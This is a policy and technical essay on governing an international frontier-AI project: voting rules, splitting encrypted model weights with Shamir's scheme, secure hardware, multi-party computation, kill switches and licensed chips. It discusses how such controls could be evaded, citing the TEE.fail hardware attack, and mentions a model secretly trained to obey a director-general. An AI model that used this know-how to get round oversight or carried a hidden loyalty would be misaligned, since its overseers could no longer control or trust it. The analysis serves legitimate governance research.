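The supply of new open-weight models also depends on governments. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, and OpenMined cites reports that Beijing is considering limiting foreign access to China's most capable systems. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that computing power, according to The Business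 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American ones. The country with the best closed models can therefore also make the substitutes for them worse.

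Under a worldwide ban on frontier training, existing open-weight models would survive, but nobody could lawfully replace them with much larger ones. If they were four months behind the frontier when the ban began, they could be well over a year behind it twelve months later. Members could still use these models for routine work, but the models would be a poor defence against attackers using newer ones.

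### Who would hold the power

An AI body's leadership would gain power from members' dependence only if it could decide for itself whom to serve. SWIFT and Anthropic both had the technical means to cut customers off, but governments made the decision because they could punish the company or the people running it.

An AI body would be in the same position if one country hosted most of its computers or controlled its board. Every hospital that adopted the body's models would then increase that country's power over the other members. Members might worry that the body's leadership had escaped everyone's control when the real problem was that one country controlled it.

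The leadership would have a better chance of acting independently if the computers were spread over several countries that disagreed, and none of them could force it to stop or continue a service. Even this might not be enough. When Washington and Brussels made contradictory demands of SWIFT in 2018, it apparently followed the side whose penalties it feared more.

A leadership free of such pressure could easily threaten a small member that had no substitute for the body's AI, without doing anything as drastic as shutting down a hospital. It could delay an upgrade to the models that protected the member's networks. This would do the body little harm, and the member might not be able to prove the delay was deliberate. The threat would be weaker if each member held its own copy of the model weights, at least until the copies became outdated.

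The body would find it much harder to threaten all its members at once, because they would be most of its customers and together could cut off its chips and electricity.

A dispute with the United States alone would hurt both sides quickly. If the United States cut power to the body's data centres on its territory, the body could reserve its remaining computers for other members, and American hospitals might lose its AI service within days. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute and could probably build a replacement sooner than anyone else, so the United States could hold out longer than the other members.

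## Guarding against the strongest member without escaping all of them

The United States could hold out longer than any other member in a dispute, so the other members would want to make the body harder for Washington to pressure. A treaty can commit members to funding years in advance, so that none of them can use the next budget as a threat. It can also give the executive head a fixed term, grant the body immunity from national courts, and leave some decisions to independent experts.

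Each protection against the strongest member also weakens the other members' control. If members have promised seven years of funding, neither the United States nor New Zealand can lawfully withhold it in the third. A fixed term that stops the United States from dismissing the head usually stops the other members too. This matters less in an ordinary organisation, whose leadership still needs the members in many other ways. A body with frontier AI might need them much less, so the same protections could put it beyond the control of all its members.

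The treaty could therefore fail if one member captured the international body or if the body's leaders escaped the members' control. It could also fail if the members built in so many safeguards that they could no longer agree on anything.

### How much protection a body needs

In April 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, about a year into his second term. American officials accused him of mismanagement. He believed they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. Forty-eight states voted to remove him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him compensation, but by then the organisation had a new head.

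Supporters of insulation worry about cases like this one and about more ordinary interference. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 blueprint for a European laboratory, warns that countries with a say over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. It recommends money up front and longer commitments afterwards, citing CERN, where governments commit for at least seven years.

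The case for keeping an international body dependent on its members is that they may have good reason to remove its head. In 2007 internal auditors accused Kamil Idris, the director general of the patent organisation WIPO, of misstating his age. WIPO was funded mainly by fees and hardly needed its members' dues, but the members had to approve its budget. They failed to do so while the dispute lasted, and Idris agreed to leave a year early. If WIPO's leaders had been free to spend its fees without approval, the members would have had much less to bargain with.

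Another objection is that international bodies are usually too weak, so both sides worry about the wrong thing. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, missed its hiring target, reaching only 36 staff, according to EU auditors cited by the Centre for Future Generations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states still control the international forums that deal with AI, while companies and other outsiders mostly take part only in consultations. None of those forums has frontier AI of its own, so the finding supports this objection only indirectly.

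The record of weak international bodies suggests that a new AI body would be unlikely to escape its members' control at the start. That record is a poorer guide to what would happen once the body had something its members could not get elsewhere. Members could also correct a body that was too weak more easily than one that was too strong, because they can add money and powers later, whereas a strong body might resist losing them. But if a joint project spent its first years short of staff, companies or rival states might overtake it, leaving it too weak to prevent the race its founders wanted to stop.

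### MacAskill's voting rule

The political scientist Autumn Lockwood Payton calls the voting procedure one of the most visible mechanisms of control in international organisations. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured a member's voting power by how often its vote would change the result. This power can be very different from the member's share of the votes. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would have all the power over any decision that needed a simple majority, because the other members could not change the outcome even if they all voted together.

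The core idea of MacAskill's plan, as Forethought describes it, is to give other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions and let the United States run things day to day. MacAskill expects that Washington would refuse any arrangement that gave it less control, and that the likely alternative is American domination without any international project.

The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for "major decisions", which include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Appointing or dismissing the head and setting the budget are not on the list. These would presumably be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. It could then dismiss a head who defied it, or keep one whom every other member opposed.

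Whether the United States could also make the major decisions alone depends on how the body counts votes. MacAskill gives 52% of the equity to the United States and 15% to the other founders. He sets aside 10% for countries in good standing and 23% for sale, and any shares that companies buy carry no votes. He does not make clear whether the two-thirds needed for a major decision is a share of all the equity or of the votes that members can actually cast. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote, since he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table uses his percentages in a calculation he does not do himself, and it leaves out any separate consent from the founders.

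| Who holds the remaining shares | Votes that can be cast | Extra votes the US needs if two-thirds is of all equity | Extra votes the US needs if two-thirds is of castable votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States buy all 23 points, and countries in good standing vote | 100 | 14.7 of the other 48 | 14.7 of the other 48 |
| Companies buy all 23 points, and countries in good standing vote | 77 | 14.7 of the other 25 | None |
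| Companies buy all 23 points, and countries in good standing do not vote | 67 | 14.7 of the other 15 | None |

If the body counts all the equity, the United States can block any major decision but cannot pass one alone. If it counts only castable votes, and companies have bought everything on sale, the American share is 52 out of 77 (67.5 per cent), just over two-thirds. Without the votes of countries in good standing, the American share rises to 52 out of 67 (77.6 per cent).

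Other states could bring the American share back down by buying shares. They would need to buy more than one of the 23 points if countries in good standing had votes, and more than 11 if those countries had no votes.

MacAskill would sell the 23 points in stages, so at first nobody outside the founders would have bought any. The United States might therefore hold two-thirds of the votes that could be cast just when the body was choosing its developer and deciding what its AI should be loyal to. At least on paper, the United States could also amend the treaty, including the rules meant to restrain it. Companies could prolong this period even without voting, because states could not buy the shares that companies had bought. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most companies of that size are American.

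Counting all the equity has the opposite problem. If companies held the 23 points and countries in good standing had no vote, members could cast only 67 votes, and a major decision would need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block it. The same percentages could give the United States complete control or give almost every founder a veto, depending on which equity counts toward the threshold, and nobody has written that rule yet.

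MacAskill's summary requires the separate consent of six of the nine founders for major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this condition. The condition would require the United States to win over five of the other eight founders, however the body counted the equity, so any four of them could block it. Under the draft as written, the United States could make major decisions alone if the equity count gave it enough votes.

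Even with the condition, some founders might have little say in the body's discussion of those decisions. Only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment would get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill does not divide the 15 points among the eight smaller founders, but if they split them by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 and the Netherlands, whose export licences the body's chip supply depends on, would have about 0.9, so neither would get a seat.

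### Other ways to count votes

Some organisations already combine two counts by dividing their members into chambers that vote separately, as Eric Posner notes in *Voting rules in international organizations*. The paper he summarises there, written with fellow law professor Al Sykes, finds all the main systems unsatisfactory. Posner and Sykes blame great powers less than the difficulty of designing a rule that lets members decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

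Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, in which a member pays the square of the number of votes it buys. Suppose the strongest member pays 100 units for 10 votes. Five smaller members that pay 16 units each get 4 votes each, or 20 votes for 80 units. Many members with moderate objections can therefore defeat one with a strong preference. But if the strongest member secretly gave 20 of its 100 units to each of four allies and spent the other 20 on its own votes, it and its allies would have about 22 votes and would win. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new or unusual for organisations to adopt soon.

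The strongest members may also refuse to join without a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states could vote on rules built into AI chips. If a rule needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only with more than n − k of them. A state without that many votes could be targeted by the others, who might slow down a chip that it uses more than they do or force it to share its technology. The paper argues that major states would probably demand an effective veto, but that states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they did not know which of them would be the target. The United States knows it leads in AI, so it has little reason to accept that risk.

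Belfield would give the allies no formal votes. He thinks consensus, one vote per country and IMF-style weighting all risk either gridlock or a defeat for the United States, so he expects Washington to decide and the allies to be consulted. The allies could agree terms before joining, complain afterwards and leave if unhappy. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft.

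Belfield's arrangement makes deadlock unlikely but allows a good deal of capture. How much depends on whether the allies can leave. They could leave during the pilot project he proposes, when companies would still be training rival models. In a later phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining frontier projects and might become the only buyer of the best chips. Allies would then have far fewer alternatives, so their threat to leave would do little to restrain Washington.

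### A board of politicians

The Centre for Future Generations would put politicians in charge of the European laboratory it proposes, arguing that AI is already political and that a "politically neutral face" would only invite governments to use back doors. Each country would nominate one representative to a Member Representative Board, and the other members would have to approve the nominee by a supermajority. Countries that invested more would have somewhat more votes. The European Commission might have a seat too, and would break ties.

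This board would appoint and replace the Executive Director, who would choose the other directors and run the laboratory without day-to-day interference. Two boards of independent experts would check the work. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish some of its findings. The other would audit compliance with the safety rules and advise on scaling up and releasing models. The leadership would report to the political board every quarter.

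Capture looks less likely here than in MacAskill's plan, mainly because the first members would be European countries and a few partners such as Britain and Canada, none of which would dominate the others as the United States would. If the United States joined later and votes depended on investment, the same rules might produce a very different balance of power.

The members would find it harder to control the leadership. They would pay for the first three years largely in advance, and a single training run could change what the laboratory's models can do between quarterly reports. The expert auditors would help, provided the leadership did not influence them. The blueprint would protect the mission board's audits from management, but it would also let that board's members propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval.

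Income might make the laboratory's leadership even harder to control as its models improved. The laboratory would publish its safer models, license riskier ones to trusted firms, and keep only the most dangerous on its own computers, selling access to them directly. The Centre for Future Generations expects that the revenue could then exceed the cost of the laboratory's programmes. The laboratory might therefore stop needing its members' money at about the time it acquired the models they had most reason to worry about.

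The blueprint's partial answer is a governance plan that would set out in advance which extra checks take effect when the models pass certain thresholds, so that members could agree on them before anyone was under pressure. The laboratory would probably also be set up as an EU Joint Undertaking, like EuroHPC. The blueprint gives the political board no formal outside overseer, but the EU's auditors already examine such undertakings every year, and a European laboratory could not ignore EU law as easily as a treaty organisation could ignore a national court.

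Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all the members and another of the founders, which would protect the original mission but risk deadlock. The members could suspend a country's vote or expel it for obstruction. Such a power might have been useful in the UN, where Russia has vetoed decisions it found inconvenient. But the grounds for punishment include deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission, and a majority could easily accuse a country of that for repeatedly voting against a dangerous model.

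### Two great powers in one laboratory

In the joint laboratory that LawAI's commentary calls OpenSeek, two great powers would watch each other. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, start from the danger that the country losing an AI race may attack before its rival wins. Sharing models would remove this danger, and copying a model costs almost nothing, but neither government could be sure the other was not keeping a better model for itself. If both put their money and best researchers into a laboratory that stayed ahead of everyone else, each would know it had the best model available. Leaks between the two countries' engineers, which companies try to prevent, would then be useful.

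Either country would struggle to capture this laboratory while the other had engineers inside it and roughly half the computing power for running its models. The laboratory's leadership would also find it hard to escape both governments' control, because if it defied them, each could fall back on the version of the model adapted for its own country, provided it held a copy. The rest of the world would have no say, so even if neither country captured the laboratory, it could still serve the two of them at everyone else's expense.

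Deadlock is the obvious weakness. Goldstein and Salib describe no board, voting rule or way to break a tie. If every change needed both governments' agreement, the leadership could choose any policy between the two governments' preferences. A disagreement over an urgent decision, such as whether to train the next model, might stop the laboratory's work.

The four powers that occupied Germany in 1945 tried a similar arrangement. Their Allied Control Council had to be unanimous on matters affecting the whole country, while each power ran its own zone. The Soviet delegation walked out in March 1948, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states. An AI laboratory that had already divided its models and computers between two governments could split in a similar way. The two countries would at least start their new race level, but the laboratory was supposed to prevent that race.

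In 2024, Belfield called a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is high. Goldstein and Salib would answer that there is little left to steal once both countries have the same model. The underlying disagreement is about whether the United States could keep a lead over China, and whether trying to keep it would be safer than giving it up. If a lead is worth having and the United States can keep it, the joint laboratory is a bad deal for Americans, even if its board works well.

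### Stopping, starting and dismissing

Some of these problems become smaller if the members use different majorities for different decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a safety board for an American government project, modelled on the five-member commission that regulates nuclear power in the United States. The board might decide low-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and require a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible. As far as possible, it would judge only technical safety, so that it did not become too powerful.

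In an international body, publishing model weights would need a large majority, because nobody can recall them. Pausing a training run would need only a few votes, since the body could resume it later, though it might fall behind rivals in the meantime. MacAskill's list of major decisions only partly follows this pattern. Deploying a model needs a two-thirds majority, so a deadlock would prevent deployment. But starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could start one alone unless the members had agreed on a scaling policy that covered it.

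The members could also decide whether to dismiss the head by a vote in which every founder counted equally. If dismissal needed five of the nine votes, the United States could neither remove the head alone nor protect one whom five others wanted gone. The head would need the support of at least five founders to stay in office. If dismissal needed eight votes, the support of two would be enough, and a rule meant to restrain the United States would mainly protect the head.

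The head of an international body that controlled frontier AI would have a lot to offer friendly governments in return for their votes, such as earlier access to a new model. A secret ballot would make these bargains harder, because the head could not check how a government had voted. But national parliaments could not check how their own delegates had voted either.

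## Splitting the model weights among member states

Voting rules restrain an international body only if the people running its computers respect the vote. A government that seized a data centre, or a dismissed director-general who still had the passwords, might use the model whatever the board decided. Under MacAskill's plan, the body would therefore encrypt its model weights and give each of the nine founding members a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

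Splitting the weights is a form of multi-party custody, in which nobody can use an asset unless several independent holders agree. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a stricter form, in which every party must consent before anyone trains or runs the model, and lists several ways to build it, most of which have hardly been tried.

The only purpose Forethought gives for the lock is to guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. A lock that needed six founders to open it would also enforce the requirement for founders' consent that the draft treaty omits, however the body counted its votes. But the draft treaty omits the lock too, and the plan includes it only "if technically feasible".

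### Shamir's threshold scheme

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing or something similar. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist needs 252 keys.

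Shamir's method uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. If the secret is the height of a parabola at x = 0, and each holder knows one other point on it, any three holders can work out the parabola and find the secret. Two holders cannot, because many parabolas pass through their points. This is a threshold scheme, usually written k-of-n, in which any k of the n holders can rebuild the secret and fewer than k learn nothing about it.

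The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, so the values wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the prime 17, the number after 16 is 0. Suppose the secret is 5 and three holders must cooperate. The person dealing out the shares picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses them to build the curve:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

| Holder | Value of f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
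|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |

For any parabola, the value at 0 equals three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. The three holders calculate 3×10 − 3×2 + 1×15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17.

Holders 1 and 2 can compute only 3×10 − 3×2 = 24, which leaves 7 after division by 17. They know that the secret is 7 plus the third share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possibility gives a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A real key would use a far larger prime, because encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possible values.

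The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new random curve that has the same value at 0. A spy who stole two shares last year and four this year could not combine the old shares with the new ones. Shamir pointed out that important people could hold several shares each, so that a company president might sign a cheque alone. Founders would have to avoid this, because if their shares were proportional to their equity, the United States would hold over three-quarters of them and could unlock the weights by itself.

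Whoever splits the secret into shares sees all of it, which would be a serious weakness if that were an American contractor or the body's own staff. Cryptographers have since developed ways for the holders to generate a key jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, already uses a threshold scheme to protect the backup of the key used to authenticate the top level of the internet's address book. Seven people from different countries each hold a part of the secret, and any five of them can together help to restore the key.

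### Why split the key and not the weights

The simplest way to share a model would be to cut the weights into nine pieces and give one to each founder. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much protection this gives. They trained image-recognition and game-playing models, wiped one layer of each, and measured how much training it took to repair the damage. Restoring an image model to its full performance took about 40 per cent as much training as the original run. Recovering slightly lower performance often took much less training, and the number of missing weights made little difference to the amount needed.

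A state holding eight of the nine pieces would therefore have a large head start. If the same ratio held for a training run that cost $10 billion, the state could complete the model for $4 billion. This is an extrapolation, because the models tested were tiny by today's standards. Martic and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had all the training data, but they thought there were probably faster ways to recover the missing piece.

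Shamir's method would leak nothing if the founders applied it to the weights themselves, but each share would be about as large as the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nine founders would need about nine terabytes of shares in total, and would have to bring about six terabytes together each time they unlocked the model.

Splitting the key is much easier. The body encrypts the weights once and can keep copies of the encrypted file in as many places as it likes. The 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so a founder's share would fit on a slip of paper. The model would survive a fire or a lost disk as long as one copy of the file and six shares remained.

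### Six founders out of nine

Under the six-of-nine rule, any four founders can block an unlocking. No single founder has a veto, including the United States, because six of the other eight could unlock the weights over its objections. The United States may not accept that, and Forethought doubts that it would accept shared kill switches for the data centres.

Suppose each founder is willing and able to supply its share 90 per cent of the time. If the founders' decisions are independent, at least six will do so 99.2 per cent of the time. The calculation adds up the chances that exactly six, seven, eight or nine take part:

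4.5% + 17.2% + 38.7% + 38.7% = 99.2% (after rounding)

But governments that share intelligence, belong to the same alliance or fear the same trading partner will often refuse together. In the next table, every founder still has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and only the number that always make the same decision changes.

| Founders that always decide together | Chance that at least six agree |
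|---|---|
| None | 99.2% |
| Three | 95.2% |
| Four | 90.0% |
| Five | 90.0% |

A group of four can, on its own, block the founders from unlocking the weights. The chance that unlocking fails rises from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent, although no founder has become less willing.

Correlated decisions are more dangerous when the founders ought to refuse. Suppose the United States wants the weights for itself, and each of the other eight founders would wrongly agree 10 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the United States finds the five partners it needs about once in 2,300 attempts. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always follow it, the United States needs only one of the remaining four founders and succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. The designers should worry about this second case because five of the nine founders belong to the same intelligence alliance.

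Requiring seven founders would cut that 34 per cent to about 5. It would also reduce the chance of a legitimate unlocking from 99.2 to 94.7 per cent, even if the founders were independent, and would let any three founders block one. Choosing founders that are less likely to act together might help more than raising the threshold, but it would make the project harder to agree on.

### After the founders unlock the model

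Encryption protects weights in storage, but to run the model, servers have to decrypt them and keep them in memory for as long as the model serves customers. ICANN's task is easier, since its staff use their key only a few times a year, inside a sealed device. An AI body would have the weights in use all day in several countries.

Whoever administers those servers might copy the weights. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at a network speed of 10 gigabits a second. The plan would also have companies develop the model, so their engineers would have the weights before anyone encrypted them. If the contractor were American and trained the model in American data centres, the US government could take the model before the founders held any shares of the weights.

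A copy is also permanent. Cheng (2025) notes in *OML*, a set of slides on how developers might distribute models without losing control of them, that once a host has access to a model, the owner cannot revoke that access. If the founders agreed to unlock a model for a year of medical research, a host could still be running it for another purpose two years later.

One answer is to make permission expire, so that the servers need fresh shares from six founders every month. This works only if the servers cannot keep a readable copy in the meantime. Monthly renewal would also make interruptions more likely. If each month's chance of renewal is 99.2 per cent, the chance of a year without a missed renewal is about 90 per cent, but it falls to 28 per cent if four of the founders always decide together. Hospitals would need a grace period after a missed renewal before the model stopped.

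Every new model needs its own encryption. Leaders who wanted to escape the member states' control could leave last year's model encrypted and train an unencrypted successor, using the unlocked model to help. The founders would have to require training software to save its results only in encrypted form, and they would need some way to check that the body complied.

Member states cannot split the know-how for training a model either. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries, but the British scientists took home what they had learned, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Engineers who had trained the body's model could train another if a government gave them enough compute. The United States has the most compute, so if it defected, splitting the weights might delay it only by the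 months a new training run takes. A smaller founder would lose much more by defecting.

This could change if AI systems did most of the research. More of the know-how would then be in the models, and a government that could not unlock them might no longer have engineers who knew how to replace them.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a chip that keeps data encrypted in the computer's memory, so that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read it. The chip can also issue attestation, a signed report of the software it has loaded. The founders could combine this with threshold custody:

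1. They agree on the exact software that may run the model.
2. The server loads the software, and its chips sign a report of what they loaded.
3. Each founder checks the report and sends its share in a form that only the protected area can read.
4. Once six shares have arrived, the software rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

The founders would not have to trust the operator with the key or the weights. They could also choose software that stopped working unless six of them renewed their permission.

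This protection need not be slow. Chrapek and Copik's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss in output on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank when the chips handled larger requests or more of them at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly steady gap between protected and unprotected runs, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

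The lowest figures come from a vendor, Confidential.ai. Its paper, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), reports a performance loss on Nvidia's B200 chips of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. The comparisons were careful, using the same machine with the protection on and off, and the independent results make the low figures plausible, but other laboratories should repeat the tests.

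Training slowed more, by 10 to 13 per cent in most of the configurations Asad and Grunseid measured on a single machine with eight chips. The protected mode also blocks the direct connection that chips in different machines normally use to exchange data. Frontier training runs on thousands of machines, so it is still unknown how much the protected mode would slow a full run.

Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds, which matters more than speed. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000, attached between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines it extracted the keys used to produce the signed reports, so an attacker could forge the reports. On AMD machines it extracted keys belonging to software running inside the protected area. The researchers also showed how to undermine Nvidia's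 protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host state would have if it occupied the data centre.

The founders would also have to trust the hardware manufacturers, since the signed reports are only as reliable as the companies that vouch for them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, and if Washington could make one of them vouch for a false report, the other founders might send their shares of the key to a machine that passed the key on. This is conjecture about what a government might order, but it suggests that secure hardware would protect the body better against its own staff than against the United States, the threat that splitting the key was meant to address.

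Trials of shared control have been small. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* described a demonstration with the company Mithril Security in which one party lent a model to another without revealing the weights and could still switch it off. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, and the institute warned that it was not ready for real use.

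OpenMined later ran a trial with AISI and Anthropic in which AISI tested a model without seeing its weights and Anthropic did not see the test questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours once both sides had loaded their material. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions were also already public. The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on such controls and make them work, but doing so with nine governments and a frontier model would be much harder.

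### Running a model that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation would remove the need to decrypt the weights. Several computers each hold a fragment of every weight, meaningless on its own, and calculate the model's answer together. Suppose one weight is 7, the sum of the fragments 3, 6 and −2 held by three founders. To multiply the weight by an input of 4, each founder multiplies its own fragment by 4, getting 12, 24 and −8. These add up to 28, which is 7 times 4, without any founder seeing the whole weight.

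Addition and this kind of multiplication take fairly little work. But AI models also contain steps that are harder to split, and for those the computers have to exchange many messages. With homomorphic encryption, one computer instead calculates directly on encrypted numbers, and only the holders of the key can read the result. The founders could split that key with Shamir's scheme.

Both methods are far too slow for a frontier model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of this kind, some of which hide only the user's input and not the weights. The largest model any of them ran with full protection had 13 billion parameters (weights), a record that has stood since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. The table gives the paper's estimates of the time needed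 to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

| Method | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two computers, with a helper that prepares random keys | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three computers holding fragments | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two computers, partly using homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
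| Homomorphic encryption, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |

An ordinary server needs a few hundredths of a second per token for a model with 70 billion weights. At 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. The fastest method in the table would still need 16 hours, excluding the preparation, in which the helper must create about 1.4 terabytes of random keys for every request. Sending those keys takes about 20 minutes even over a fast local network.

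The rows are hard to compare because the researchers used different machines and assumptions. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one pair of the 62 systems. But even if the projections were far off, these methods would still be hundreds of times too slow. Most of the systems also assume that participants may try to see private data but will follow the rules. Founders worried about defection would also need protection against cheating, which would slow the computation further.

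Sending data between member states would add to the delay. For a model with 70 billion weights, the methods that rely on exchanging messages send between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token. Over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second, that takes 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the computers are. Governments could build much faster links, but each round of messages would still have to cross an ocean between their data centres.

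There has been progress on small models. *MOAI* (2026) reports running BERT, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in 2.36 minutes per input on a graphics chip, averaged over 256 short inputs processed together. Such methods might suit a model that made a few important decisions a year, or a safety test on a small system, but they could not serve the hospitals and tax offices of nine countries.

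As a compromise, Cheng proposes protecting only a small but essential part of the calculation. That would be much faster, but his own analysis shows that someone who could ask the model unlimited questions could eventually reconstruct what it does. The DeepMind results on missing layers suggest that a rich state might be able to retrain the protected part without questioning the model.

### Whether the lock binds the leadership

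The plan's rationale mentions the risk of American defection but not the risk from the body's own leadership. Locking only the stored weights would do little to restrain a director-general whose staff are already running the decrypted model. If the director-general were dismissed, the staff could keep the model running until somebody cut the power, and they could take a copy with them if another government offered them data centres.

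Secure hardware and monthly renewal would make the lock a much stronger check, because the leadership could not read the weights and the model would stop unless six founders kept supplying their shares. Renewal also changes who benefits from a divided board. If unlocking is permanent, four founders who support a dismissed director-general can stop the others from opening the stored copy for a new operator, while the director-general keeps running the copy already unlocked. With monthly renewal, the director-general needs the support of six founders to keep the model running, and a deadlock shuts it down.

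Splitting the key could also help members replace the leadership. If each founder kept a copy of the encrypted file as well as its share of the key, any six could decrypt the model and hire someone else to run it. They would still need the operating software and enough compute, and the compute would be hard to get without the United States, which would host half the body's data centres. If the leadership held the only copies of the file, rebuilding the key would not give the founders access to the model.

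The founders would also need to check what was in the file. Leaders who expected a dispute could deposit an old model, or one they had secretly trained to obey the director-general. Test runs would expose an old model quickly but might not detect a hidden loyalty. Six governments could then follow the unlocking rules exactly and still end up using a model in their ministries that obeyed the director-general.

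## Giving member states switches over the computers

Member states that distrusted the model, or the people running it, might still be able to stop the computers. The body could build kill switches into its data centres, or use chips that stop working unless governments keep renewing a licence. It could also spread its sites among several countries, so that each host government controls only some of them. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

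| Method | Who acts | What stops | How fast | Can members undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Founders' leaders, or inspectors at the site | Every computer at the site | Seconds or minutes after the command arrives | Yes, though the body may lose the latest part of a training run |
| Licensed chips | Founders that decline to renew the licence | Every chip under that licence | When the current licence runs out, perhaps in days | Yes, with a new licence, unless somebody has destroyed the keys |
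| Dispersed sites | The host government | Only the sites on its territory | Hours or days | Yes, if the host reconnects them |

### Kill switches

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four. They consider shutting down a whole site a dependable last resort, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point.

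Switching off the computers takes ordinary technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it requires cutting both the main supply and the backup power. Other governments could then check the site's electricity use to confirm that the machines were off.

MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches, although his draft treaty does not mention them. Like the split weights, the switches guard against American defection. But soldiers who occupied a data centre in the United States could disconnect it from outside networks before a foreign leader sent the command, or restore the power afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, so they do not address such questions of sovereignty.

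A remote switch would work better against the body's own leadership. A dismissed director-general would have no soldiers to guard the power supply, and the host government could send police to help the other members, unless it had sided with the director-general.

### Chips that need a licence

A host can defeat a remote switch by blocking the signal. A dead man's switch avoids this problem because it acts when a signal stops arriving, like a train brake that comes on when the driver lets go of the handle.

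Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed one for AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as some of its addition. A block would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has an allowance of zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
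2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever grants permission.
3. That authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

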